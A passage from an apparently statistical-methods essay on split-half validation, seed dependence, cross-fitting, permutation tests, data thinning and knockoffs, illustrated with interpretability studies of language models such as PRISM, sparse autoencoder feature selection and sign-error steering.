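| Any other result (fail) | 27% | 95% |

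A real effect of this size fails the split-half criterion 74% of the time, while a nonexistent effect fails almost 100% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a failure lowers the probability of a real effect only from 50% to 43%. A pass raises it to over 99%.

The most likely result for such an effect is that both estimates have the same sign but one interval includes zero. This counts as a fail, but it favours a real effect because it is ten times as likely with an effect of this size as with no effect. In the sequential use, where the evidence has to come from the validation half, the same result provides almost no evidence either way. A validation estimate with the right sign and an interval that includes zero occurs about 47% of the time with a real effect of this size and 47.5% of the time with no effect.

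*Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Pawel, Roos and Held, 2025) gives an example from two trials of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for a lung disease. The effects are log rate ratios, and negative values favour the drug.

| Trial | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RESPIRE 1 | −0.49 | −0.85 to −0.13 |
| RESPIRE 2 | −0.18 | −0.53 to 0.16 |
| Both combined | −0.33 | −0.58 to −0.08 |

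The two-trials rule rejects this result because the second interval includes zero. The two estimates differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which is too little to conclude that the drug worked in one trial and not in the other. The combined 95% interval excludes zero, but this is a weaker standard than the rule. To match the rule's error rate, Pawel and colleagues calculate a 99.875% interval, which includes zero (−0.71 to 0.05). The trials therefore provide some evidence of a benefit, but not enough to meet the regulators' standard.

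A researcher who named an effect in advance can report a mixed result from the two halves by giving both estimates, the combined estimate with its interval, and a statement that the effect failed the two-half rule. If the researcher used the discovery half to choose the effect, the conclusion should rest on the validation half alone. For case B, a suitable report would be: "We chose layer 7 because disabling it caused the largest fall in the discovery half (4.0 points). In the validation half, the fall was 1.5 points (95% t interval −1.2 to 4.2). This does not confirm an effect, but does not rule out a fall of up to about 4 points."

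Inflated discovery estimates can also cause later studies to fail, because researchers use them to decide how many units to collect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a first trial that suggests a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that a harmful event occurs at 65% of the usual rate. The researchers calculate that they need 500 patients to confirm it. If the true ratio is 0.92, they need about 27 times as many, so the second trial will probably fail, and they will learn little about the drug from that failure. A researcher planning a validation half should base its size on the smallest effect that would matter. For 80% power at validation, that half alone must be as large as an ordinary study with 80% power.

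A study can conclude that an effect is absent or negligible only if its interval contains only negligible values. If a change of less than 1 point is too small to matter, the whole validation interval must lie between −1 and 1. With prompts as variable as those in case B, this would require nearly 60 validation prompts, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

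## How the verdict depends on the split, and what can replace a single split

Two researchers can apply the two-half rule to the same data with different random seeds and reach opposite verdicts, an objection Cox raised in 1975. For an effect named in advance, the full-sample z is enough to calculate how often this will happen.

In case B of the layer 7 example, one half averaged 4.0 and the other 1.5. The mean of all 20 prompts was 2.75, so the halves lie 1.25 above it and 1.25 below it. Every division into equal halves has this form, because the two half means must average to the full mean:

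one half = full estimate + D

other half = full estimate − D

A new seed changes only D. Each half mean has √2 times the full mean's standard error, so the difference between the halves has twice the full mean's standard error. D is half of this difference, so its standard deviation over random splits equals the full-sample standard error. D is also roughly normal unless the sample is tiny. In *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, León and Anderson (2026) call the two half-estimates a mirror pair and show that the same form holds approximately for regression coefficients and log hazard ratios.

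The halves agree in sign whenever D is smaller in size than the full estimate. In units of the standard error, this gives:

share of splits with matching signs = 2Φ(|z|) − 1

The share of random splits in which the signs match is one minus the two-sided p-value, so reporting that the signs matched in 97% of random splits is equivalent to reporting p = 0.03.

For a pass, the weaker half must also lie 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 full-sample standard errors. No split can pass if |z| is below 2.77. Above that:

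share of splits that pass = 2Φ(|z| − 2.77) − 1

| Full-sample z | Two-sided p | Splits with matching signs | Splits that pass | Chance that at least one of ten splits passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 18% | 86% |
| 3.45 | 0.0006 | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 4.42 | 0.00001 | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

If the researcher in case B had named layer 7 in advance, the z of 3.2 would have passed with about one seed in three. The split in that example was unlucky, since only about 15% of random splits leave the halves that far apart. Case A has a z of 4.5 and would pass with about 90% of seeds.

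In other words, the two-half rule requires |z| to exceed 2.77 plus a random penalty, the size of D in standard errors. The penalty averages 0.8 and depends only on the seed, so it adds no information about whether the effect is real. Averaged over many studies with no effect, the two formulas give the earlier figures of 50% sign agreement and one false pass in 800.

The formulas assume that each half's standard error is exactly √2 times the full sample's. With ten units in each half, the standard errors vary from split to split, so the shares are approximate. Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow in halves of ten, so using them lowers the cutoff from 2.77 to about 2.6.

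### Shopping for a seed

A result with a z of 3.0 has an 18% chance of passing on the first split, but an 86% chance of passing at least once in ten splits. If a researcher reports only the seed that worked, the methods section looks the same as if they had drawn a single split.

Trying seeds until one passes does limited damage when a single effect was named in advance. No seed can make the effect pass if its full-sample z is below 2.77, so even unlimited tries raise the false-pass rate only from 0.125% to about 0.56%. The practice is much more harmful in the sequential use, because each new seed also creates a new discovery half, from which the researcher may choose a different feature. With 10,000 irrelevant features, each seed adds another 2.5% chance of a false pass, and the chance of at least one false pass in ten seeds is roughly a fifth.

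Readers can check a published pass if the effect was named in advance and the paper reports the estimate and standard error for each half. They can average the two estimates, calculate the full-sample z and apply the formula. If that z is 2.9, only about 10% of seeds would have produced a pass. The researcher may have been lucky, but it is reasonable to ask how they chose the seed.

### Counting consistent splits

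One response to an arbitrary split is to draw many and count how often the result holds. León and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory subgroup identification in the heterogeneous Cox model*, use this idea to search clinical trials for patients whom a treatment may harm. The documentation for ForestSearch, León's software for the method, gives the steps:

1. List every subgroup defined by one or two characteristics, such as men aged 50 or under. Keep those with at least 60 patients and at least ten events, such as deaths, in each treatment arm.
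2. Keep the subgroups with an estimated hazard ratio of at least 1.25, where values above 1 mean harm.
3. Divide each remaining subgroup at random into two halves, for example 400 times. Count a split as consistent if both halves have a hazard ratio of at least 1.
4. Among the subgroups with at least 90% consistent splits, choose the one with the highest share. If there are none, report no subgroup.

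León and Anderson show that step 3 estimates something already known from the full subgroup. The mirror-pair argument gives the share of consistent splits as 2Φ(z) − 1 for positive z, where z is the subgroup's log hazard ratio divided by its standard error. The share is 90% when z is 1.645, so the 90% requirement is an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. It is much less strict than it sounds because a split counts as consistent whenever both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. For both halves' 95% intervals to exclude zero in 90% of splits, z would have to be 4.42.

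The closed form also shows how the 90% requirement would change the published error rate and power. The ForestSearch documentation reports a 4.9% chance of wrongly flagging a subgroup of 60 patients if the true hazard ratio is 0.75 for everyone, and 80% power at a true hazard ratio of about 1.94. These calculations require only one consistent split, not 90% of splits. With the same assumption of 33 events in the subgroup, the 90% requirement would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.7% but raise the true hazard ratio needed for 80% power to about 2.4. Both sets of figures apply to a single subgroup, not to a search through many.

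### Cross-fitting and averaging over splits

Averaging the two halves' estimates over many splits doesn't help when the effect was specified in advance, because the average is always the full-sample estimate. It helps when the researcher needs some of the data to choose or train something.

In two-fold cross-fitting, the researcher trains a model on each half and tests it on the other, as in Mosier's double cross-validation, then averages the two results. Suppose a model trained on 20 stroke patients predicts the naming scores of the other 20 with an average error of 8 points, and a model trained on the second group predicts the first group's scores with an average error of 10. The cross-fitted error is then 9 points. With ten folds, each model can train on 36 of the 40 patients. The method assumes independent units, so all of a patient's sessions must stay in the same fold.

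Cross-fitted results still depend on the seed. Ritzwoller and Romano (2024), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, reanalysed a study of 890 vocational trainees in India, some of whom received information about prospective jobs. Ritzwoller and Romano estimated the effect of this information on employment using five-fold cross-fitting with many different random divisions of the data. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 9.4 to 13.1 percentage points, with a typical standard error of 5.4 points, and the choice of division could determine whether the effect was significant. They also used cross-validation to choose which of 48 characteristics to keep in a model of data on 390 election candidates in Sierra Leone. Across random divisions, the two most common results were keeping 14 characteristics and keeping none, each with a probability above 20%.

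Their solution is to keep drawing splits until the average is stable. The researcher first chooses the largest difference ξ that would be acceptable between two people running the procedure on the same data, and the acceptable chance β of exceeding it. After each new split, they estimate the variance of the average so far, which is the variance between splits divided by the number of splits. They stop when:

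variance of the average ≤ ½ × (ξ / z₁₋β/₂)²

Here z₁₋β/₂ is 1.96 when β is 5%. The factor of ½ accounts for the variation in both researchers' averages. In the Indian study, estimates from single five-fold divisions had a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points. Averaging about 39 divisions each would give two researchers a 95% chance of agreeing to within half a point. They would need about 156 each to have the same chance of agreeing to within a quarter of a point.

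The rule requires no assumptions about how the data arose, although its error rate is accurate only when ξ is small. It makes a result repeatable but cannot remove a bias that every split shares. Ritzwoller and Romano acknowledge that a researcher could still run the whole procedure many times and choose the result they prefer. The researcher would gain less by doing so, because the results would barely differ.

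A stable average also needs a valid confidence interval, and the usual formula doesn't apply because the same units serve for training in one split and testing in another. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for such averages. It shows that they are approximately normal in large samples and gives their variance relative to an estimate tested on every unit:

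| Procedure | Relative variance |
|---|---|
| One split, tested on half the data | 2 |
| Ten random splits, each tested on half the data | 1.1 |
| Cross-fitting | 1 |

Cross-fitting gives a standard error about 29% smaller than a single half does. In data on households in Ghana, repeated cross-fitting was better than earlier methods at detecting whether a model could predict poverty 13 years ahead.

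Fava's theorem allows very complex models but assumes that the trained model approaches a fixed limit as the sample grows. This is doubtful when a researcher picks the strongest of 20 brain regions and none of them matters, because the selected region will keep changing no matter how many patients there are. Fava also warns that the normal interval may be too narrow for comparing two models, and develops a separate method for that comparison. The cross-fitted average can also be hard to interpret. If half A selects region 3 and half B selects region 8, it combines the effects of two regions.

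Researchers can also combine valid p-values from several splits by doubling their average. The result is a valid p-value however strongly the splits overlap. Suppose five splits give validation p-values of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15. Their average is 0.043, so the combined p-value is 0.086, which is not significant at the 0.05 level even though four of the five splits were. The method is this conservative because it allows any kind of dependence between the splits. Ritzwoller and Romano write that a test at level α compares the average with 2α, but the threshold should be α/2. If every split gave the same p-value, the average would fall below 2α with probability 2α, twice the intended error rate.

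When each split selects its own region or subgroup, the combined p-value tests only whether there is an effect somewhere. *Machine learning analysis plans for randomised controlled trials* proposes such a test for whether a treatment works differently in different patients, and compares it to the F test in an analysis of variance, which can show that some groups differ without showing which. The researcher has to fit another model to describe the subgroup.

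### Permutation with a maximum statistic

If a computer can repeat the whole search, there is no need to split the data to correct for it. In the stroke example, with 40 patients and 20 brain regions:

1. Calculate all 20 correlations between damage and naming, and record the largest in absolute size.
2. Shuffle the naming scores among the patients, leaving their scans unchanged.
3. Calculate the 20 correlations again and record the new maximum.
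4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.

The p-value is the share of maxima, counting the original, that are at least as large as the observed one. This is the minP adjustment described earlier, with the largest correlation in place of the smallest p-value, so similar regions again need a smaller correction. With 20 unrelated regions, the largest correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. If all 20 regions were always damaged together, 0.31 would be enough. PRISM uses cluster-enhancement statistics, a variant that gives more weight to effects supported by neighbouring ones.

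The gain over splitting can be large. If a region's true correlation with naming is 0.5, its observed correlation will exceed the 0.46 threshold about 60% of the time. It will be significant in both 20-patient halves less than 40% of the time, even ignoring the risk that the researcher picks a different region in the discovery half.

The main assumption behind shuffling the scores is that, without a real effect, any patient could equally well have had any of them. This fails if some patients are related, or if age affects both damage and naming. The researcher must then restrict the shuffling, for example to patients of similar age. The researcher must also repeat every analysis choice on each shuffle. Someone who tried two naming scores and three exclusion rules has to run all six combinations each time.

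León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, also use a maximum to correct their subgroup search. With only two continuous characteristics and four cut-points for each, the search can include up to 136 subgroups. They raise the cutoff high enough that, if every subgroup benefited by at least a specified amount, the largest z among all candidates would exceed it in only a chosen share of trials. The calculation accounts for patients who belong to several subgroups. In a German breast cancer trial, the nine subgroups that passed the 90% consistency screen were far from separate findings, because all nine were defined partly by the oestrogen receptor.

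Even when the largest subgroup effect is significant, its estimate is still inflated. León and Anderson reduce the inflation by giving the patients random weights, repeating the selection many times and subtracting the average amount by which the reweighting raises the winning subgroup's estimate. The correction is incomplete when several subgroups have similar effects, and it removes about 71% of the inflation when all of them are exactly tied.

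### Data thinning

Data thinning and the closely related data fission divide each measurement instead of the units. Suppose a patient makes 12 naming errors. The researcher tosses a coin for each error to assign it to a discovery count or a validation count, and the result is seven and five. If the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the random variation in the two counts is independent.

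For normally distributed measurements, the researcher adds random noise to make one copy and subtracts the same noise to make the other. If a score of 60 has a known standard deviation of 3, the noise is drawn with that standard deviation, and a draw of 2 gives copies of 62 and 58. The copies are a mirror pair, as before, but the noise comes from a random number generator instead of the division of units. The result still depends on a seed, and thinning recovers none of the lost power when both copies have to pass.

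Thinning is useful when every unit has to appear in both parts. For example, a researcher might sort patients into groups by their error patterns and then test whether the groups differ in number of errors. Using the same errors for both steps would guarantee a difference. Thinning lets the researcher form the groups from the discovery counts and compare them on the validation counts.

Thinning requires the noise to follow the assumed distribution. If repeated tests of one patient would give a mean of 10 errors and a variance of 30, instead of the Poisson variance of 10, the two thinned counts would have a correlation of 0.5. Noise that shaped the groups would then also affect the validation counts. Both parts also contain the same patients, so a finding may not extend to other patients.

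### Knockoffs

The knockoff method accounts for a search through many features by comparing each one with an artificial counterpart, called its knockoff. The researcher constructs the knockoffs without using the outcome. Each knockoff has the same relationships with the other features as the original does, and swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

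The researcher then fits one model to the features and knockoffs together. For each feature, W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive values arose by chance. To keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features, at or below 10%, the researcher finds the smallest threshold t for which:

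(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

If 30 features have a W of at least 0.2 and two have a W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30 = 0.1, so all 30 can pass. The numerator is always at least 1, so at this level the method selects either at least ten features or none. It therefore cannot confirm a single important region among 20.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model. A sparse autoencoder had extracted 32,768 features from one of the model's layers. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity across 4,096 film-review sentences and tested which of these features helped predict whether a review was positive. The procedure selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%. By the formula, at most 11 features can have had a W at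 or below the negative of the threshold.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar's knockoffs assume a normal distribution, but sparse autoencoder features are often exactly zero. The third-ranked feature was active on only 5% of inputs, while a normally distributed knockoff is almost never zero. The false discovery rate could therefore differ from 10%. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but later claims to make no assumption of normality.

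Some conclusions also go too far. Enkhbayar writes that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the method limits the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies, not the share in one set. The method also does not show that the 383 unselected features carry no information about sentiment. The paper treats features with strongly negative W as misleading, although chance produces such values for irrelevant features too. The reported accuracy of 77.4% comes from the sentences used to fit the model, so it does not test the selection on new data. The knockoffs are random and Enkhbayar reports only one seed, so the paper does not show how much the list of selected features could change with another.

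Even a perfect list would show only which features predict the outcome. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of changing a feature. In one example, they gave Gemma-2-9B, another language model, the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that their selection method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, but association was also a poor guide to effect across four combinations of model and autoencoder. Among features that had an effect when switched off, predictions based on association gave the correct sign of the effect for only 17–35%. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output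 responds to small changes, gave the correct sign for 91–97%.

### The case for a fixed split

Permutation and cross-fitting require a search specified fully enough for a computer to repeat, thinning requires a full model of the noise, and knockoffs require the full distribution of the features. A fixed split requires only independent units and an unused validation half.

This matters most when people explore the data themselves. A researcher may look at plots for weeks, notice that two patients seem unusual, read their notes and develop a new hypothesis. No program can repeat that process on 10,000 shuffled datasets. The researcher cannot repeat it on a second random split either, because they have already seen patients who would be in the new validation half. With a single split, the validation test remains valid after all of these choices, provided that the researcher made them using only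 the discovery half.

A fixed split is easy to audit. If the researcher publishes the seed and the list of assignments before the analysis, others can check that the reported halves match. Recording when the validation half is opened, or having a third party hold it, gives some protection against the researcher looking at it early. To prevent researchers from trying several seeds and keeping the most favorable one, they can commit to a seed they cannot control, such as the result of a future public lottery draw.

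Guo and colleagues used a fixed, unequal split, selecting features on 7,063 prompts and measuring the effects of changing them on another 1,755. Studies can also combine a split with the other methods. A researcher who carries five brain regions forward from the discovery half can test them in the validation half with a permutation maximum instead of a Bonferroni correction. The researcher can choose those regions through any amount of informal exploration in the discovery half, because the shuffles only have to repeat the five validation tests.

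## Studies of model internals

PRISM and three other studies from 2026 each search a network using one part of their data and test the findings on another part. They differ most in whether the second part contains new noise, new questions, new families of words, or new errors from several models.

### A cluster of layers that replicated

Guan and colleagues (2026) developed PRISM (Perturbation-based Regional Interpretability through Subtraction Mapping) to find which layers of a model produce which naming errors. They applied it to LLaVA 1.6, the picture-naming model from the aphasia study. For each of the model's 40 layers, the method compares the phonemic and semantic errors that appear when noise disturbs that layer. Phonemic errors sound like the right word, while semantic errors resemble it in meaning, such as "dog" for "cat". Subtracting semantic from phonemic errors gives a profile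 across the layers, which is positive where noise favours phonemic errors.

Testing the 40 layers one by one would require a correction for 40 tests and would ignore the fact that neighbouring layers tend to behave alike. Researchers could instead set a threshold and look for long runs of layers above it, but the result would then depend on the threshold. PRISM uses threshold-free cluster enhancement, a technique from brain imaging that takes every threshold into account. Each layer receives a score:

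score = ∫₀ᵗ √e(h) × h² dh

Here t is the layer's test statistic, and e(h) is the length of the unbroken run of layers around it whose statistics are all at least h. The square root of e(h) and the square of h are the usual defaults for brain images. A layer with a t of 4 and no support from its neighbours scores 4³/3, or 21.3. In a run of nine layers that each have a t of 3, every layer scores √9 × 3³/3, or 27. A moderate effect across many layers can therefore score higher than a stronger effect in one layer.

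The p-values usually come from the permutation maximum described earlier. PRISM treats each perturbation seed as a subject, so the natural version of the test reverses the whole profile for a random selection of seeds, recalculates all 40 scores and records the largest. Each layer's score also depends on neighbouring layers, so the edges of a significant cluster are uncertain.

According to Yang and colleagues, PRISM found a cluster of deep layers that favoured phonemic errors, and the cluster replicated on held-out splits. The opposite pattern, in which layers favour semantic errors, had a consistent sign but was not significant, so it would fail the two-half rule. Yang and colleagues do not give their criterion for replication or the sizes of the splits, so it is unclear whether the phonemic cluster would pass. A matching sign alone would be much weaker evidence than a significant result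 in the held-out data.

The study treats seeds as subjects, which suggests that the splits divided the seeds. If so, even a significant result would be weak evidence, because new seeds hardly change the measurement. Splitting by picture would be a stricter test, since a few unusual pictures could have produced the cluster.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared a perturbed model with 278 people with aphasia. Yang and colleagues report that the model did not produce formal errors, real words that sound like the target, in clinically comparable proportions. The model makes few of these errors, which is a particular concern because a handful of pictures can then determine where along the layers they seem to arise.

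PRISM also examined people with post-stroke aphasia, but the replicated cluster Yang and colleagues describe concerns the model, and they give no figures for the patients.

Yang and colleagues see PRISM and their own aphasia study as "convergence from independent directions", since both single out phonological errors and both point to the deeper half of the network. Their independence is limited, because both studies used the same model and all eleven PRISM authors also co-wrote the aphasia study. The layers do not match well either. In the aphasia study, the correlation between model and patients peaked at layer 22, in the deeper half, for correct answers, but at layer 19 for formal errors and layer 8 for neologisms (invented words unlike the target).

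The peak correlation for formal errors, 0.27 at layer 19, is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the model shares no pattern of formal errors with patients. With 175 pictures, a correlation that large has a p-value of about 0.0004, or 0.014 after a Bonferroni correction for 40 layers. The result could still be a fluke, but it deserves a test, which a split by picture could provide. If the true correlation were 0.27, the validation half would detect it about 70% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because 0.27 is the highest of 40 values and is therefore likely inflated.

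### Choosing layers with three pairs of countries

New test questions allow a stronger check than new noise. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied how a model gets from "Which continent is Kenya located in?" to "Africa". They wanted to separate what specifies the country from the knowledge of its continent in the model's activity at the end of the question. Their main test on ordinary questions used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with 36 layers.

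1. Record the model's activity for six fitting countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe. The differences between the continent averages define two axes that represent continent knowledge.
2. Take a pair of countries from different continents, such as Kenya and China, and subtract the activity for one from the activity for the other. Remove the part that lies along the two continent axes, and the part that reflects choosing between two facts supplied in a prompt. The remainder is the request direction for that pair.
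3. Ask about the same countries in two other wordings. At a chosen layer, move the activity along the request direction to the other country's side.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts towards the other country's continent, and whether the activity in later layers moves towards that continent too. Compare the effect with those of eight random changes of the same size.

Wei and colleagues used three pairs of countries to choose the layers for step 3, then tested that fixed choice on 24 other pairs. Each pair yields four questions, from two countries and two wordings, but the researchers count it as one unit. Treating the 96 test questions as independent could have understated the standard error by up to half.

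Three pairs are very few for choosing among 36 layers. A layer with no effect will still shift all three pairs in the expected direction one time in eight, so if none of the layers had an effect, four or five would look promising by chance on average. A poor choice of layer lowers the chance of finding a real effect but does not bias the test on the 24 new pairs. With 24 pairs, a test at the 5% level has 80% power for an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

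Wei and colleagues also use a sign rule, under which an effect is stable if it is positive in the selection partition and both validation partitions. Assuming independent partitions, a nonexistent effect named in advance would pass one time in eight. If the researchers picked the effect because it was positive in the selection partition, only the other two partitions test it, and it would pass one time in four. The retest on 24 new pairs adds bootstrap intervals, which make it much stricter than the sign rule.

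Testing on new pairs could have revealed that the chosen layers worked only for the three screening pairs. Wei and colleagues calculated a new request direction for each test pair from the first wording of the question, so the test supports their method for finding directions but cannot show that a single direction works for every country. All the questions concern countries and continents, and the method might fail for other subjects, such as authors and books.

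Wei and colleagues also found an error that splitting the data could not have revealed. Some of the changes in step 3 were so small that they rounded to zero in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. An intervention that rounds to zero has no effect in the selection data or the test data, so the direction would appear irrelevant in both. They switched to 32-bit numbers for these experiments and checked the change actually written to the model. Later experiments on paired questions used bfloat16, so Wei and colleagues compare only the general patterns across the two sets of experiments, not the sizes of the effects.

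In Qwen, reversing the request direction began to alter the continent knowledge in later layers only after the direction had grown stronger, and while that knowledge was still forming. Wei and colleagues found this order in a "diagnostic reanalysis" of activity they had already recorded, so it is less secure than a prediction fixed before the test.

The pattern varied across the three models in the paired-question experiments. In Gemma, the layers for routing, the process of directing the model to the relevant knowledge, partly overlapped with those for content. In Llama, routing had no effect over any sustained range of layers. Wei and colleagues also found that in later layers the models depended less on a general request direction but still depended on the content. They limit this "handoff" to the general direction because the pair-specific direction still had a late effect in Qwen. The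 paper's introduction describes the sequence as the way language models retrieve knowledge, which is a broader claim than results from three differing models can support.

### Replacing a measure that failed

If a preregistered measure turns out to be bad, researchers can use a held-out sample to continue. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. Ideally, an autoencoder has separate features for "apple", "banana" and "pear", but it may represent all three mainly through a shared "fruit" direction. Zhang and colleagues derived the conditions under which sharing is more efficient.

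Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each feature in use costs λ, and the part of each member that the shared direction misses has a squared size of α². Separate features reproduce the activity exactly at a cost of λk. One shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The two costs are equal at:

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With three active members and an α² of 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.75. Both options then have a loss of 2.25, and at a higher λ sharing has the lower loss. In all 30 settings tested with simulated data, the λ at which sharing began to have the lower loss in at least half the samples was within 15% of the prediction. This check mostly confirms the algebra, since it compares the same two losses. Autoencoders trained on simulated data matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

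The researchers tested a consequence of the theory on a real language model. They predicted how families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, should rank in the relation between parent and child features. Their preregistered measure scored individual prompts and had a baseline of 1/K for a family with K members. A family of two would score 0.5 at baseline and a family of ten 0.1, so the measure largely reflected family size.

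Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a measure for whole families, which they developed on 50 discovery families. For each family, they calculated how closely the autoencoder's features matched the parent concept and subtracted the average match for the child concepts. They then correlated this difference with the theory's predicted ordering, controlling for family size. They used the family's average direction at layer 6 and its first principal component at layer 11.

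Before scoring any held-out families, the researchers fixed how to build and filter families, which direction to use at each layer, and how to calculate the correlation. They also kept the discovery families' parent concepts and words out of the held-out set.

| Layer | Discovery correlation | Held-out correlation | Held-out families | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 | −0.74 to −0.42 |
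| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 | −0.96 to −0.82 |

The intervals in the table are rough calculations based on the number of families. Both held-out correlations have the predicted sign and are far from zero, so they would comfortably pass the two-half rule. They are slightly weaker than the discovery correlations, as expected when a measure is chosen for its performance. The drop at layer 6 could easily be due to chance.

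The held-out test was necessary because the choice of direction made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with artificial families, which had the same number of children but drew them from other families. For both frozen measures, none of 500 random regroupings gave a correlation as strong as the real one, so p was 1/501, or 0.002. The average direction at layer 11 gave a p-value of only 0.108. If the researchers had used one kind of direction throughout, they would have lost one of their two main results. If they had tried both kinds on all the families and reported the better one, readers could not have told how much of the correlation came from that choice. Only two measures were tested on the held-out families, so correcting for two tests raises each p-value only to 0.004.

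The artificial families keep the sizes of the real ones but mix up the meanings, which rules out family size as the source of the correlation. Held-out families alone could not rule this out, because an effect of size would replicate in any number of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial families do not match the real ones on all of the following: word frequency, length of the feature vectors, position in the WordNet hierarchy and similarity between words. An effect of any of these could also recur in both sets.

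The filter also limits the result, which applies only to the kinds of families that pass it. At layer 11, the filter removed 39 of the 80 held-out families. The researchers fixed it in advance, so they could not use it to discard inconvenient families.

The frozen test also measures how the autoencoder's features are arranged, not whether the model uses them. In an exploratory follow-up at layer 6, adding the parent direction to the model's activity made words for the parent category more likely, and reversing the direction made them less likely. But adding a child direction produced the same median shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the family's directions together and do not claim to have found a unique "fruit" feature. All the autoencoders for a real model came from Pythia-160m, a small language model, so it is unknown whether the ordering holds in other models.

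### Predictions with numeric pass marks

An effect's sign and interval can establish that it exists even if it is too small to be useful. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, set minimum results in advance. They studied math solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculates correctly. In their main example, Qwen-2.5-72B gives a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of a wrong minus sign. They asked which layers write the sign and whether changing the model's activity there can correct it.

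The researchers collected errors and correct answers from five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. They used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose a few layers in each model, such as layers 77 and 79 of Llama-3.3-70B, and a direction in the model's activity that separates minus from plus. They also wrote down predictions for each model, the results needed to pass, and which cases each percentage would count. They recorded all of this in git, a version-control system, before scoring a held-out batch of 2,253 new cases.

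Fixing the denominators in advance prevents researchers from excluding cases after seeing the results, which a frozen analysis can still allow. For example, a researcher who sees 13 corrections among 20 errors might find a reason to exclude six of the failures and report 13 of 14. A git record makes changes to the denominators visible if someone else has a copy from before the test. Otherwise, the person who keeps the record could rewrite its history.

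The two batches were not random halves of one sample, and in some cases their composition differed greatly. For Llama's integration problems, the model wrote a minus in 38 cases and a plus in seven in the discovery batch, compared with 16 and 52 in the held-out batch. Suppose a layer always pushes towards minus by 1 logit (a unit of the model's scores for possible next words). Its average push towards whichever sign the model wrote would be +0.69 in the discovery batch and −0.53 in the held-out batch. Under the two-half rule, these results would have opposite signs even though the layer did the same thing in both batches. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by analysing plus and minus cases separately.

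They use this separation to classify layers, based on a bootstrap interval for how strongly a layer pushes towards plus when the model wrote a plus. If the interval lies below zero, the layer pushes towards minus even though the model wrote a plus, and they call it a stamp. If it lies above zero, the layer strengthens the sign the model is writing, and they call it an amplifier. If the interval includes zero, they leave the layer unclassified.

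Layer 79 of Llama acted as an amplifier in every comparison, though one had fewer than 15 cases. Layer 58 of Gemma acted as a stamp on wrong determinant answers (−0.98 logits) but as an amplifier on correct determinant answers (+2.30) and wrong integration answers (+0.66). A random split that mixed these cases would have given both halves a similar average and hidden the reversal. These figures combine the discovery and held-out batches, so they are more descriptive than the preregistered scores, which used only held-out cases.

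The main test subtracted the sign direction from the model's activity just before it wrote the sign. On held-out integration problems, this changed Llama's wrong minus to a plus in 13 of 14 cases (Wilson interval 69% to 99%). In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, the success rate ranged from 24% to 70% across combinations of task and model. Neither subtracting a random direction of the same size nor intervening at control layers had a comparable effect.

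Agarwal and colleagues also ran the same intervention on correct answers. It pushes the model away from minus whether or not minus is right, so it breaks correct answers that need a minus but should leave those that need a plus unchanged. In Llama, none of 72 correct plus answers changed, though the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 5%. In Mistral-Small, the intervention broke correct answers of every kind, so some of its apparent corrections may have come from general disruption. Testing only errors would not have revealed this difference.

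The intervention barely worked in Phi-4, even though the model's sign decisions were at least as easy to locate as those of the other models. In 97% of its determinant errors with a clear preference for one sign, the strongest push came in the last quarter of the network, the highest share of the five models. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the intervention changed between 4% and 93% of errors. The researchers attribute the weak effect in Phi-4 to the number of layers involved, about 15, and to the strength of the model's preference. The median lead of the written sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one.

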